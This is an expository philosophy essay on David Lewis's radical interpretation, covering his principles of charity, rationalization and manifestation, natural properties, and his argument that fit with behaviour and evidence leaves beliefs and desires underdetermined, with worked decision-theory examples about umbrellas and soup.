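# Lewis's radical interpretation and the role of natural properties in fixing what people believe, desire and mean

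## What radical interpretation asks, and the concepts it uses

Radical interpretation is the problem of working out what a person believes, desires and means from facts that mention no beliefs, desires or meanings. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the American philosopher David Lewis posed it about an imagined man called Karl. Suppose we know everything about Karl as a physical system: how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the mass and charge of every particle in his body, his physical history, and what would have happened to him physically had things gone differently. The task is to work out from these facts whether he thinks it is raining, whether he would like it to stop, what he means by any noise he makes, and so on for the rest of his beliefs, desires and meanings.

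Lewis was answering W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson. Quine imagined a translator among speakers of an unknown language and argued that nothing in their behaviour could settle whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* lays out this argument. Davidson, Quine's student, asked in *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974) how someone who doesn't understand a language could test a theory of what all its sentences mean, and concluded that any such theory must also describe some of the speakers' beliefs.

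### Determination, not discovery

Lewis imagines an all-knowing interpreter who starts with Karl's complete physics and ends with his complete psychology. The interpreter only dramatizes the question Lewis is asking: "how do the facts determine these facts?" That question would remain without the interpreter, and Lewis warned against reading it as a question about how anyone could find out about Karl.

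Lewis illustrates the difference in *Reduction of Mind*, a later survey of his views, with a grid of a million tiny spots, each either light or dark. Together the spots form a picture with a face in it. They determine the picture, because it could not differ in any way unless some spot differed. This is true whether or not anyone looking at the grid notices the face.

Lewis presupposed that Karl's mind depends on the physical facts, so that two Karls exactly alike physically could not differ in what they believed, desired or meant. He described this as a minimal materialism. It is minimal partly because he let the physical facts include the physics of astral bodies, should there turn out to be any, and partly because facts about the mind might depend on physics without anyone being able to state them in the language of physics. The presupposition also allows that some questions about Karl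 have no answer. If the physical facts don't settle whether he believes something, nothing else does, and the same question would be unsettled for any physical duplicate of him.

### The four bodies of fact

Lewis sorted the facts about Karl into four groups and labeled each one. The right-hand column gives examples based on the Pig Latin sentence that Lewis attributed to Karl.

| Label | What it contains | A sample entry |
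|---|---|---|
| P | Karl as a physical system | At noon Karl's lips and larynx move in such a way that a certain pattern of sound leaves his mouth |
| Ao | Karl's beliefs and desires, in our language | At noon Karl believes, to degree 0.99, that snow is white |
| Ak | Karl's beliefs and desires, in Karl's language | At noon Karl believes, to degree 0.99, what "ownsnay isyay itewhay" expresses |
| M | The meanings of Karl's sentences | "Ownsnay isyay itewhay" is true if and only if snow is white |

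Lewis records Karl's attitudes twice, as Ao and Ak, because someone could know all of Ak, a list of every sentence Karl accepts and how firmly, without knowing what he thinks about anything. We need M to relate the two. M includes the conditions under which whole sentences are true and a grammar, which describes how the sentences break up into parts and what each part contributes.

An interpretation of Karl fills in Ao, Ak and M completely. To be correct, it must more or less satisfy six principles about how people's beliefs, desires and meanings normally relate to one another and to what people sense and do.

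### What makes a state a belief

Lewis thought that those principles help to define what a mind is, and are not just rules of thumb for guessing what is in someone's mind. He reached this view through a general account of how theories give meaning to new words.

Lewis (1972) explained the view in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* with a story about a country-house murder. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr. Body. The detective gives many details, including that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and that X handed Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The listeners have never heard of X, Y or Z, but they can follow the story because it gives each of the three a role. If the story turns out to be true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, it follows without any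 further decision that X is Plum.

Lewis put this formally by writing the whole story as one long sentence T[t₁, …, tₙ], where the t's are the new names. Replacing the names with variables gives T[x₁, …, xₙ], which contains only words that the audience already understood. The new names refer to whichever things, taken in order, are the only ones that make T[x₁, …, xₙ] true. This defines all the names together without circularity, because none of them appears in T[x₁, …, xₙ].

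Common-sense psychology is a story of this kind, with "belief", "desire" and "pain" in the places of X, Y and Z. It consists of familiar generalizations about how someone in a certain combination of mental states, on receiving certain stimuli, tends to go into certain further states and move in certain ways. A belief is whatever state plays the role that these generalizations give to belief. This is functionalism about the attitudes, though Lewis was unsure whether the label fitted him. Functionalism leaves open what the state is made of. Lewis expected it to be a pattern of neural activity in human beings, but it might be something else in a Martian. He required only that most of the generalizations hold, so there could still be beliefs if one of them were false. He later added that people know this psychology the way they know the grammar of their own language. They can tell when a particular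 explanation of someone's conduct violates it, but they can't write out its rules.

So a state counts as a belief because of what it *typically* does, which raises the question of whose typical case matters. In 1974 Lewis had asked only about Karl. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admitted that this was too individualistic and illustrated the correction with a pocket calculator. In one mass-produced model, a certain hardware state amounts to having a particular number stored in register 17. If one machine is defective, so that this state lacks its usual causes and effects, we would still say that the machine has that number in register 17, because that is what the state amounts to in machines of its kind. Likewise, the best interpretation of Karl comes from the scheme that best fits his kind overall, even if it fits him badly.

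The correction makes Karl's beliefs depend, to a limited extent, on what goes on in other people. Lewis granted that this conflicts with a strong intuition that Karl's mental states depend only on Karl, and he called his position a compromise. The correction also adds another source of indeterminacy, because Karl belongs to many kinds, broad and narrow, and it may be unclear which one is relevant.

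### Worlds, credences and utilities

A state's causal role can mark it as a belief, but to say which belief it is, we also need contents to assign to it. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, an exposition and defence of Lewis's theory, Elliott compares contents to the numbers we use for temperatures. A warm room has no number inside it, but we assign numbers to temperatures because relations between numbers (greater, less, in between) mirror relations between temperatures. On Elliott's reading, we likewise assign contents to Karl's states to keep track of what normally causes them and what they normally cause.

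Lewis built these contents out of possible worlds. A possible world is a way things could be, with every detail settled. The proposition that it will rain on Karl this afternoon is the set of all the worlds where it does.

Karl may be uncertain which sort of world he lives in. His credence in a proposition is his degree of belief in it, a number from 0 to 1, and his credences together form a probability distribution over the worlds. Bets can make these numbers more intuitive, as in Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory*. If Karl's credence in rain is 0.3, a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 30 cents for him.

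Evidence changes credences. Suppose that Karl's 0.3 credence in rain divides into 0.24 for worlds where dark clouds gather in the morning and 0.06 for worlds where they don't, while his 0.7 credence in a dry afternoon divides into 0.12 with dark clouds and 0.58 without. That morning he sees dark clouds. Under the standard updating rule, he should discard the worlds without dark clouds and keep the proportions among the rest. His new credence in rain is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.12), or two thirds.

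Desires come in degrees too. A utility is a number for how much Karl wants things to turn out a certain way, on a scale whose zero and unit we may choose as we like. Here are some utilities for the afternoon:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Karl takes an umbrella | 6 | 7 |
| Karl leaves it at home | 0 | 10 |

The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability given that option. Taking the umbrella won't affect the weather, so the weights are Karl's credences in rain and in a dry afternoon. Before he looks up, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 7 = 6.7 and leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7, so leaving it is better. After he sees the clouds, the expected utilities are about 6.3 for taking it and 3.3 for leaving it, so taking it is better.

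Radical interpretation reverses the direction of decision theory, which works out an act from credences and utilities. It starts from P, which includes the light that reached Karl's eyes and the closing of his hand around an umbrella handle, and works out his credences and utilities. Lewis took the mathematics to be a tidy version of something common sense already contains, and real people to approximate it. He did not suppose that anyone has so many exact numbers in their head, or that ordinary people are ideally rational.

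Lewis also wanted contents to capture what is in Karl's head, which everyday reports of belief often fail to do. In an example he took from the philosopher Saul Kripke, Pierre has heard of a pretty city under the name "Londres", so we report that Pierre believes London is pretty. If the city had been Bristol and everything in Pierre's head had been the same, the report would have been about Bristol. Ao should contain the part common to both cases, that the city he has heard of as "Londres" is pretty.

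Lewis came to treat the content of a belief as a *property* that the believer ascribes to himself, rather than as a set of worlds. He made this change because of beliefs like the following. If Karl has forgotten who he is, he might think "I am a fool" while denying that Karl is a fool. No set of worlds captures that belief, because it concerns his own place in the world and not what the world is like. The new account also covers beliefs about the weather. To believe that it will rain is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where it will.

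### Properties, grue and naturalness

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, identified properties with classes. The property of being a donkey is the class of all donkeys, including the merely possible ones in other worlds, and to have the property is to be a member of the class. Any class counts as a property, however miscellaneous, so there are a great many properties. The grid of a million spots allows 2^1,000,000 different pictures, and since every class of pictures is a property, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) properties for a picture to have or lack. Nearly all of them are impossible for anyone to name or even think about.

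Properties are so abundant that, as Lewis wrote, they "carve reality at the joints" and "everywhere else as well." Any two things, whether they are perfect duplicates or have nothing obvious in common, share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, so sharing a property is trivial.

The most famous of the unwanted properties comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. For a given future time *t*, a thing is *grue* if and only if it is either green and observed before *t*, or blue and not observed before *t*. A thing doesn't have to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But emeralds first observed after *t* will be green if the first generalization is true and blue if the second is. Everybody expects them to be green. Philosophers call properties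 like grue *gruesome*.

Lewis's remedy was to single out an elite minority of classes, which he called the natural properties. They are the properties "whose sharing makes for resemblance" and the ones relevant to what things can cause. Green things, though varied, resemble one another in a way that grue things do not. The perfectly natural properties are the fundamental ones. Lewis left it to physicists to discover which these are, with mass and charge as likely examples. Other properties are less natural, to varying degrees. Being metallic, for instance, may be natural to some degree even if all metals share no single basic feature, provided that every metallic thing has at least one of a close-knit family of such features.

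Lewis offered more than one way to ground the distinction, and did not choose between them. One way uses universals, which the Australian philosopher David Armstrong believed in and took to be sparse entities wholly present in each thing that has them. A class is then perfectly natural when its members are exactly the things that share some one universal. Another way does without universals and takes it as a basic fact that some classes are natural and others are not.

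According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish, and being composed entirely of carbon dioxide molecules is more natural than being a cappuccino. "Natural" in this sense has nothing to do with being untouched by human hands. Those who accept the distinction hold that it would be the same even if no intelligent creature had ever lived. Sceptics reply that the distinction projects human interests onto the world.

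Lewis posed the problem of interpreting Karl in 1974, nine years before he introduced natural properties in *New Work*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*, the idea that some properties make for objective similarity is notably absent from his earlier work. The 1974 account did not distinguish between green and grue as such. Each picks out a class of things, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" each pick out a set of worlds, and a probability function can assign high probability to either set.

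## Lewis's constraints: charity, rationalization, manifestation and three more

Six principles connect the four bodies of fact about Karl. Each limits how we may fill in his attitudes or his meanings.

| Principle | What it constrains | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Ao, given P | Karl believes and desires what he ought to |
| Rationalization | Ao, given P | Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reason for his behaviour |
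| Truthfulness | Ao and M | Karl has the attitudes of someone who takes part in a convention of speaking truthfully |
| Generativity | M | Finitely many fairly simple rules yield the meanings of all Karl's sentences |
| Manifestation | Ak (and slightly Ao), given P | Karl's beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say |
| Triangle | Ao, Ak and M | Karl's attitudes are the same in his language as in ours |

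Lewis did not think the list was final. The six principles overlap, some might be redundant, and he might have missed others. But he required every principle to be something everyone already accepts, because the principles together define belief, desire and meaning, and everyone has those concepts. A theory that drew on specialist science would define different concepts.

The principles also do not guarantee that Karl has a mind. The claim that nearly every human being has a system of beliefs, desires and meanings that conforms to them is a further, empirical one. Lewis thought it so well confirmed that we take it for granted.

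### Charity

Under charity, we represent Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to by our own standards. Lewis anticipated the objection that these standards are only our opinion, and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

In a crude version of the principle of charity, we assign Karl the same beliefs and desires as our own, so far as the other principles allow. Lewis illustrated it with Davidson's phrase about finding the speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good".

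The crude version gives the wrong result when Karl's circumstances have misled him. Suppose his kitchen clock stopped at four, and at six he looks at it and has no other evidence of the time. We know that it is six, so under the crude version we would credit Karl with that belief too. It would be more charitable to credit him with the mistaken belief that it is four, which we would have formed from the same evidence.

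Lewis's improved version generalizes this. There must be some one inductive method (a way of getting from evidence to beliefs) and some one system of basic values that work for both Karl and us. If we call them I and V, the requirement is:

| | For us | For Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive method | I(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs | I(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs |
| Basic values | V(our beliefs) ≈ our desires | V(Karl's beliefs) ≈ Karl's desires |

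The values row starts from beliefs because most desires depend on them. If Karl thinks the well is poisoned, he can share all our basic values and still not want the water.

Everything in the table holds only approximately, as Lewis stressed. Upbringing gives people different evidence, but it also changes their methods and values. Lewis's examples were learning to distrust hasty generalizations and acquiring a taste for raw eel. If common sense included an exact account of these effects, we could build it into the principle. Otherwise we have to idealize them away and avoid applying the principle too strictly.

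Charity also applies to what Karl believed before he had any evidence. As Elliott points out, what someone believes after learning from experience depends on what they believed at the start. A person who was confident from the start that emeralds are grue could see all the emeralds we have seen and still expect the next ones to be blue. If anything in the 1974 account prevents us from interpreting Karl that way, it is charity, and only because we don't reason like that ourselves.

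Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, raise two difficulties. One is that what counts as charitable depends on the interpreter. Three charitable interpreters with different beliefs, desires and evidence would interpret the same person in three ways. Lewis's improved version of charity partly solves this problem by allowing for differences in evidence, but interpreters with different methods or basic values would still disagree about that person.

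Their other difficulty is circularity. To work out what Karl should believe after some experience, we need to know what the experience was evidence of, and how likely he already thought the hypothesis was, given that evidence. Both are facts about his mind, which we were supposed to work out. Elliott replies that we can interpret Karl's experiences and beliefs together, without settling his evidence first. A state that round things typically cause is a good candidate for being the experience of seeing something round, but only if it also leads to the beliefs and behaviour we would expect from someone who has seen something round. I think this answers the circularity objection, but it means that we can't apply charity by itself.

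The philosopher Adrian Piper objects to the values row. In the book chapter *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*, Piper argues that Lewis is not entitled to basic *intrinsic* values, because his model makes value depend on what individuals happen to desire. Piper also argues that people mostly don't have the same values. The first objection seems to me less serious than the second, since Lewis needs only a common pattern leading from beliefs to desires, whatever makes the desired things valuable. On the second, Lewis can ask for a rough similarity among human beings, and he did think some basic desires were too strange to ascribe to anyone (his later example was a craving for a saucer of mud). But the more people's values vary, the less charity determines about Karl's.

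### Rationalization

If Karl's arm goes up at noon, rationalization requires us to attribute to him beliefs and desires according to which it is good for his arm to go up then.

Lewis hoped to state this as a condition on expected utility. The condition applies to a suitable set of propositions about what Karl does at noon, exactly one of which must be true. We work out the expected utility of each from the credences and utilities we have ascribed to him. The proposition that is true according to P should have the highest expected utility, or tie for it. The ascribed attitudes also need to be coherent enough to allow the comparison.

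Lewis used "behaviour" to mean bare bodily movement. The term covers Karl's fingers moving along certain paths with certain forces, but not his signing a check, because whether the movements amount to signing a check depends partly on his intentions, which P doesn't include. Lewis allowed that the principle could instead be applied to acts like signing a check, with P and Ao together supplying the description.

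A lot depends on which propositions are "suitable", a term the 1974 paper doesn't define. According to Elliott, Lewis later took Karl's options to be things that he can make true at will, described as specifically as his control over them allows. Elliott discusses a problem case from the philosopher J. Robert G. Williams, the option-fatalist, who is always certain that she can do exactly one thing, which is the thing she then does. Her act has the highest expected utility because it is her only option, so rationalization by itself would let us interpret anybody as an option-fatalist. Elliott answers that charity rules this out, because someone who began with reasonable beliefs and had a normal life would not come to believe such a thing.

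Taken literally, the expected-utility condition is very demanding. Critics have often understood Lewis to mean that the correct interpretation makes Karl as rational as possible, a reading Elliott calls a myth. An interpretation can make Karl too rational, since it is part of common sense that people cut corners and make mistakes.

### Two explanations of an umbrella

In a simpler version of the umbrella example, Karl hears thunder and picks up his umbrella, which will keep him completely dry. Suppose that carrying it lowers his utility by 1, getting wet would lower it by 10, and his credence in rain is 0.7. Then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of −1, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.7 × (−10) = −7. Taking it is better, so these beliefs and desires rationalize what he did.

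So do some very different ones. Suppose instead that Karl is almost sure the afternoon will be dry, but has a horror of getting wet:

| | Credence in rain | Cost of getting wet | Taking it | Leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First interpretation | 0.7 | 10 | −1 | −7 |
| Second interpretation | 0.05 | 140 | −1 | −7 |

Since the expected utilities are identical, rationalization doesn't favor either interpretation. To choose between them, we need both the principle of charity and the fact that it thundered, which P includes as sound reaching Karl's ears.

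Suppose that we, having lived ordinary lives, would start the day with a credence of 0.25 in rain and would think thunder seven times as likely on a wet afternoon as on a dry one. On hearing thunder, we would multiply the odds of rain by seven, from 1:3 to 7:3, a credence of 0.7. So on the first interpretation, Karl reasons just as we would. To have a credence of 0.05 after the same thunder, he would need to have started the day with a credence below 0.01, or to think thunder about six times as likely on a *dry* afternoon. If he has lived an ordinary life, he has no reason for either, so the first interpretation is more charitable.

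If Karl grew up somewhere with frequent thunder and hardly any rain, our own inductive method, applied to that history, might also yield a credence of 0.05. The improved version of charity would then support the low credence, and rationalization would require that he mind getting wet more than 20 times as much as carrying an umbrella. The crude version of charity would still give him our expectation of rain.

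Even when we know that his credence is 0.7, we can infer from his carrying the umbrella only that getting wet is more than about 1.4 times as bad for him as carrying it. To narrow this down, we would need to look at more of his behaviour and assume that his basic values are something like ours.

In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, Piper argues that anything Karl does trivially confirms both charity and rationalization, on one way of understanding them. This is nearly true of rationalization alone, because we can usually invent a desire to suit the act. It is less convincing about the two together, because the thunder counts against the second interpretation even though that interpretation explains Karl's behaviour perfectly.

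I think the 1974 wording has a worse gap, because it mentions only the evidence Karl has actually had and the things he actually does. Elliott gives the example of a fear of clowns. Karl might be in a state that would make him run from clowns but never meet one, so we never need the fear to explain anything he does. P includes the facts about what he would have done, but the two principles as written don't use them. Elliott quotes a 1980 passage in which Lewis filled the gap by requiring that an interpretation also match how Karl would have been disposed to act if his experiences had been different.

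### Manifestation and the principles about language

Under the manifestation constraint, Karl's dispositions to speak should normally reveal the beliefs he can express in his own language. The sentences he could be made to utter should normally be among those that express things he firmly believes, unless Ao includes a special reason for him to deceive us or keep a secret.

The manifestation principle covers only beliefs. Lewis thought there should be a companion principle for desires, but he didn't see quite how to state it, and he didn't explain why. The difficulty may be that when Karl announces "I want the rain to stop", he is asserting something, so manifestation already treats the remark as showing a belief about what he wants. The summary in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further than Lewis did and extends manifestation to desires.

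Truthfulness connects Karl's attitudes with what his sentences mean. Lewis's example is the Pig Latin cry "Ionlay!" If M makes it true when a lion is present, then Karl should want not to utter it unless a lion is present, and when he hears it, he should believe that there is one. He should also believe that the people he talks with have the same desire and respond in the same way, that they expect all this of him, or at least don't expect the contrary, and so on. These attitudes are Karl's part in a convention.

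Generativity concerns only M. Karl's language has far too many sentences for M to be a list, so a finite set of rules must yield their truth conditions, preferably in a fairly uniform and simple way. Lewis was open-minded about the format of the rules.

The triangle principle requires that translating a sentence make no difference to how strongly Karl believes or desires what it expresses. If "ownsnay isyay itewhay" has the same truth condition as "snow is white", and Karl believes to degree 0.99 what the Pig Latin sentence expresses, then he believes to degree 0.99 that snow is white. Lewis added that this works only if truth conditions are "of a sufficiently rich sort". If M specified only whether each sentence is actually true, all true sentences would have the same truth condition, and Karl would have to believe every truth to the same degree.

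### Three orders of solution

Lewis compared three ways of using the principles to get from P to everything else. He built the first on Davidson's work. In Lewis's terms, Davidson starts with Karl's beliefs as expressed in Karl's language, and solves for M and for the beliefs in Ao together. Lewis had to add some steps so that the method could start from P alone:

1. Use charity to fill in Ao provisionally.
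2. Use manifestation to read the beliefs in Ak off Karl's dispositions to speak, leaving out cases where the provisional Ao gives him a reason to deceive.
3. Revise the beliefs in Ao and fill in M together. The result must satisfy the triangle principle and strike a balance between charity and generativity.
4. Use rationalization to revise the desires in Ao, and the triangle principle to carry them over into Ak.
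5. Check whether the revised Ao would have changed the result of step 2. If so, go back to step 2 with the revised version.

Lewis doubted that this was adequate. It never uses truthfulness, and it uses rationalization to constrain Karl's desires but not his beliefs. It relies too heavily on what Karl says, at the expense of the other things he does. Lewis suspected that step 3 might have many solutions taken by itself, even if the full problem has roughly one.

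The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example of Davidson's in which someone regularly calls emeralds "blue". We could take her to mean *green* by the word and be right about emeralds, or to mean *blue* and be wrong about them. Davidson held that nothing in the world settles which interpretation is correct. But suppose she also has to match an emerald to one of two unlabelled cloths, and she picks the green one. Her choice is evidence about what she believes, and it doesn't depend on what her words mean.

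The second method, which Lewis was inclined to favour, uses evidence like this from the start. First we fill in all of Ao, using rationalization and charity. At this stage we treat Karl's speech as just more bodily movement to explain. Next we use his attitudes about speech to fill in M, using truthfulness and generativity. Finally we get Ak from Ao and M by the triangle principle.

On this method, manifestation is redundant. Suppose we have already established that "Ionlay!" is true when a lion is present, and that Karl wants to avoid saying it when there isn't one. Rationalization applies to his utterances as well as to his other behaviour, so he should normally say "Ionlay!" only when he is confident that there is a lion. By the triangle principle, that confidence is also a belief in what "Ionlay!" expresses. His beliefs therefore show in his speech without a separate constraint requiring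 them to.

Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, notes that even when Lewis later discussed reference purely as a question about language, he still said it would be better to begin with attitudes. Stalnaker doubts that Lewis's account of reference in language can be restated as an account of thought without assuming that people think in something like a language.

The third method is to fill in everything at once and see how well the result satisfies all six principles. We would have to do this if splitting the problem into stages threw away information. Lewis said that this "would be no great defeat". His imaginary interpreter won't mind trying every possible solution, and Lewis regarded the order of work as a side issue.

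### How much may stay unsettled

Lewis accepted two kinds of indeterminacy, one of which concerns the parts of sentences. Even if we know the truth conditions of all Karl's sentences, there may be several ways to divide them into parts and assign meanings to those parts. Davidson imagined taking "Rome" to refer to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is then true in exactly the same circumstances as before. Lewis thought it hopeless to deny this kind of indeterminacy unless something more than generativity constrains the meanings of the parts.

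The other kind of indeterminacy arises when no interpretation satisfies all the principles perfectly and several compromises are equally good. Lewis mentioned the confused desires of a compulsive thief. Saying that the thief wants the things he steals makes sense of his behaviour, but saying that he doesn't credits him with more reasonable desires. There may be no fact about which is right. Elliott, in *Of Mice and Madmen*, calls this trade-off indeterminacy and agrees with Lewis that it is likely to occur but unlikely to be widespread enough to cause serious trouble.

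Lewis rejected a third kind of indeterminacy, in which two interpretations satisfy every constraint perfectly and yet disagree about what Karl believes, what he desires, or when his sentences are true. He knew of no convincing example, and he said that a proof that the known constraints allow two such solutions would only show him "that we have not yet found all the constraints."

He called this his credo, and it is not an argument. Any counterexample would just count as evidence that a constraint is missing. The credo still has some content, because Lewis could add only constraints that belong to common sense, ones that people would recognize as what they had believed all along. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, however, hold that radical interpretation has failed if Karl really has a definite belief that the physical facts and the constraints leave open.

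### Karl as a member of a kind

Lewis reprinted the article with postscripts in *Philosophical Papers* (1983). In the first postscript, which includes the comparison with the defective calculator, he applies the principles to a whole *scheme* of interpretation rather than to Karl alone. A scheme is a function from the total physical state of any member of Karl's kind at a moment to that individual's attitudes and meanings. The best scheme is the one that best fits the principles overall, across different individuals, times, and ways those individuals might have been.

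Karl desires fame if he is in the state that the best scheme treats as a desire for fame, even if that desire would explain nothing he does. Lewis noticed that human brains, unlike calculators, might differ so much that the relevant kind includes only Karl and versions of Karl, in which case the correction would make little difference.

If several schemes tie for best but assign Karl different attitudes, his attitudes are indeterminate to that extent. Lewis thought we could then credit him with only the attitudes that all the tied schemes assign or, more daringly, with every attitude that any of them assigns.

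The postscript allows for people whose beliefs have little rational connection with what they do, so long as such people are exceptions. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, in *Delusions and Madmen*, argue against building rationality into the concept of belief at all. They accept that anyone who has beliefs *ought* to hold them rationally, but reject the further claim that having beliefs guarantees some degree of rationality.

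Elliott argues that the postscript also creates a new problem, which depends on the size of the human population. One person makes almost no difference to what is typical of millions. If a tall man in Los Angeles changed places with a man in New York who is two feet shorter, the average height would change by about 150 nanometres in Los Angeles and about 70 in New York.

Suppose the best scheme identifies pain with a certain neural state, N. We can construct a rival scheme that agrees with it about everyone except Karl, for whom it identifies pain with another state, K, that he is in whenever he eats toast. Across billions of people, the state of being in K if you are Karl and in N if you are anyone else has practically the same typical causes and effects as N. The rival therefore conforms to common-sense psychology about as well as the original, even though it implies that Karl is in pain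 whenever he eats toast. Elliott concludes that, on Lewis's theory as it stands, for any coherent set of mental states, there is likely to be a best-fitting scheme that assigns it to Karl.

By Lewis's own credo, this would show that a constraint is missing. Elliott draws a similar lesson and takes the problem as a reason to refine Lewis's functionalism rather than reject it. One repair Elliott discusses gives naturalness a new role, in which it could count against identifying pain with a state as gerrymandered as the one in the rival scheme.

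## Why fitting behaviour and evidence leaves beliefs and desires open

In 1974 Lewis said that if someone proved that the known constraints allow two conflicting solutions, this would only show that a constraint was missing. In *New Work* he gave a similar proof. Suppose we know how Karl would respond to any evidence he might receive, but assume nothing about which beliefs and desires are reasonable. When he orders soup, we can't tell whether he wants ordinary soup or soup that will turn foul as soon as he stops observing it.

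### Fit and humanity

The proof relies on a new grouping of the constraints on beliefs and desires. Lewis now divided them into principles of fit, which he put first, and principles of humanity. Principles of fit connect the content of a state with its typical causes and effects. His examples run from Karl's surroundings to his behaviour:

- Round things in front of the eyes should typically cause the state that we interpret as seeing something round.
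- That experience should typically add the belief that something round is there, along with any adjustments the new belief calls for.
- Beliefs and desires that make raising a hand a good means to Karl's ends should typically cause an intention to raise it.
- That intention should typically cause the hand to go up.

Principles of humanity apply to the contents of Karl's attitudes. Like the improved version of charity, they favour attitudes we would consider reasonable in someone who has lived Karl's life. Elliott finds three kinds of principle in Lewis's writings. One limits what people can want for its own sake, another limits which hypotheses they find plausible before they have any evidence, and the third counts against highly gerrymandered contents. All three are presumptions that other facts about Karl can override.

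The 1974 principle of Rationalization falls under fit. So does the part of Charity about updating beliefs on evidence, while the part about starting beliefs and basic values falls under humanity. Elliott points out that the match is only rough, since Lewis's 1974 principles are meant for interpreting one man, while those of 1983 apply to types of state that many people share.

Elliott compares contents with temperature readings, which helps to explain why there are two groups. Many scales mirror the relations between temperatures equally well, so we also have to choose a zero and a unit. Fit corresponds to mirroring the relations, and humanity corresponds to choosing the zero and unit. The comparison is imperfect, because Celsius and Fahrenheit readings can describe the same warmth, whereas two interpretations that fit Karl equally well may attribute different desires to him.

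On this view, a state's content describes its causal role but doesn't explain it. The state is usually Karl's whole system of beliefs and desires, since Lewis thought common sense provides little guidance on how the system divides into separate beliefs.

Fit, like rationalization, doesn't require Karl to be ideally rational. Elliott calls the standards that help define belief and desire "near-enough" standards. Karl can therefore be irrational because his attitudes are related to his evidence and behaviour in some abnormal way, or he may be normal and fall short of ideal rationality only in the ways everyone expects people to.

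### What fit can tell apart

Fit fills the gap in the 1974 wording by covering what Karl would have done if his evidence had been different. Elliott reconstructs the main principle as setting two necessary conditions for interpreting a state as a certain set of credences and utilities. For any evidence, the state that would follow must be one we interpret as the same utilities with credences updated on that evidence. That later state must also cause whatever behaviour then has the highest expected utility.

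Two explanations fit Karl's decision to carry an umbrella. On the first, he expected rain after the thunder and considered getting wet 10 times as bad as carrying the umbrella. On the second, he thought rain very unlikely but considered getting wet 140 times as bad as carrying the umbrella. Now suppose he had instead seen a patch of blue sky, which he considers half as likely on a wet afternoon as on a dry one.

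| | Credence in rain at the start | After blue sky | Expected cost of leaving the umbrella | What he would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.4 | Take it |
| Second explanation | 0.0075 | 0.0037 | 0.5 | Leave it |

If Karl would have taken the umbrella anyway, the second explanation is harder to defend. We could keep it by supposing that he has strange beliefs about blue sky, but those would affect how he responded to other evidence.

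Elliott thinks that critics miss this when they treat charity and rationalization as independent. Hattiangadi, for example, compares the constraints to voters who each rank the possible interpretations. Ms Charity ranks them only by the evidence Karl has had, and Ms Rationalisation only by his behaviour. Neither ranking depends on what he would have done after seeing blue sky, so no way of combining them can take it into account. Elliott accepts the voting metaphor if the voters are fit and humanity, and fit counts for much more than humanity.

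Lewis thought beliefs and desires were real inner states that cause behaviour. Elliott counts it as another misreading to say that for Karl to have certain beliefs and desires *just is* for him to behave in certain ways in response to evidence. Lewis rejected that view as a kind of behaviourism, and he later described the 1974 paper as "too behaviouristic".

### The exchange of equivalent worlds

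Lewis proved that fit isn't enough by using a simplified picture in which an interpretation consists of two functions. C gives each possible world a probability, and represents Karl's credences before he has any evidence. V gives each world a number for how desirable it is, and represents his basic values. The argument then goes like this:

1. When Karl receives evidence E, we update C in the standard way, discarding the worlds where E is false.
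2. The score of an action is the average V of the remaining worlds in which he performs it, weighted by C.
3. C and V fit Karl if, whatever evidence he received, he would then do something with the highest score.
4. Call two worlds equivalent if all of Karl's evidence and all of his behaviour are the same in both. No evidence he could receive would eliminate one without the other, and no action of his occurs in only one of them.
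5. Sort the worlds into classes of equivalent worlds. The score of an action then depends only on the total C of each class and on the average V within it, weighted by C.
6. If two equivalent worlds exchange their values of C and V, neither of these quantities changes. Every action has the same score as before, whatever the evidence, so the new interpretation fits Karl exactly as well as the old one.

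As a formula, the score of action B after evidence E is

Σ C(w)V(w) / Σ C(w),

where both sums run over the worlds w in which E and B are true. Exchanging the pairs of two equivalent worlds only changes the order in which we add the terms.

In world 2 of a four-world example, the soup Karl leaves in the bowl turns foul as soon as he stops observing it, and he never finds out. In world 4 he orders nothing, but any soup he ordered would have turned foul in the same way.

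| World | What happens | C and V before | C and V after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Karl orders, and the soup stays soup | 0.45 and 10 | 0.05 and −10 |
| 2 | Karl orders, and the soup turns foul once unobserved | 0.05 and −10 | 0.45 and 10 |
| 3 | Karl doesn't order, and soup is the ordinary kind | 0.45 and 2 | 0.45 and 2 |
| 4 | Karl doesn't order, and soup is the kind that turns foul | 0.05 and 2 | 0.05 and 2 |

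Before the exchange, ordering scores (0.45 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10)) / 0.5 = 8 and not ordering scores 2, so Karl orders. After the exchange, ordering still scores (0.05 × (−10) + 0.45 × 10) / 0.5 = 8, so he still orders. But now, given that he orders, he is 90% confident that the soup will turn foul, and he wants it to.

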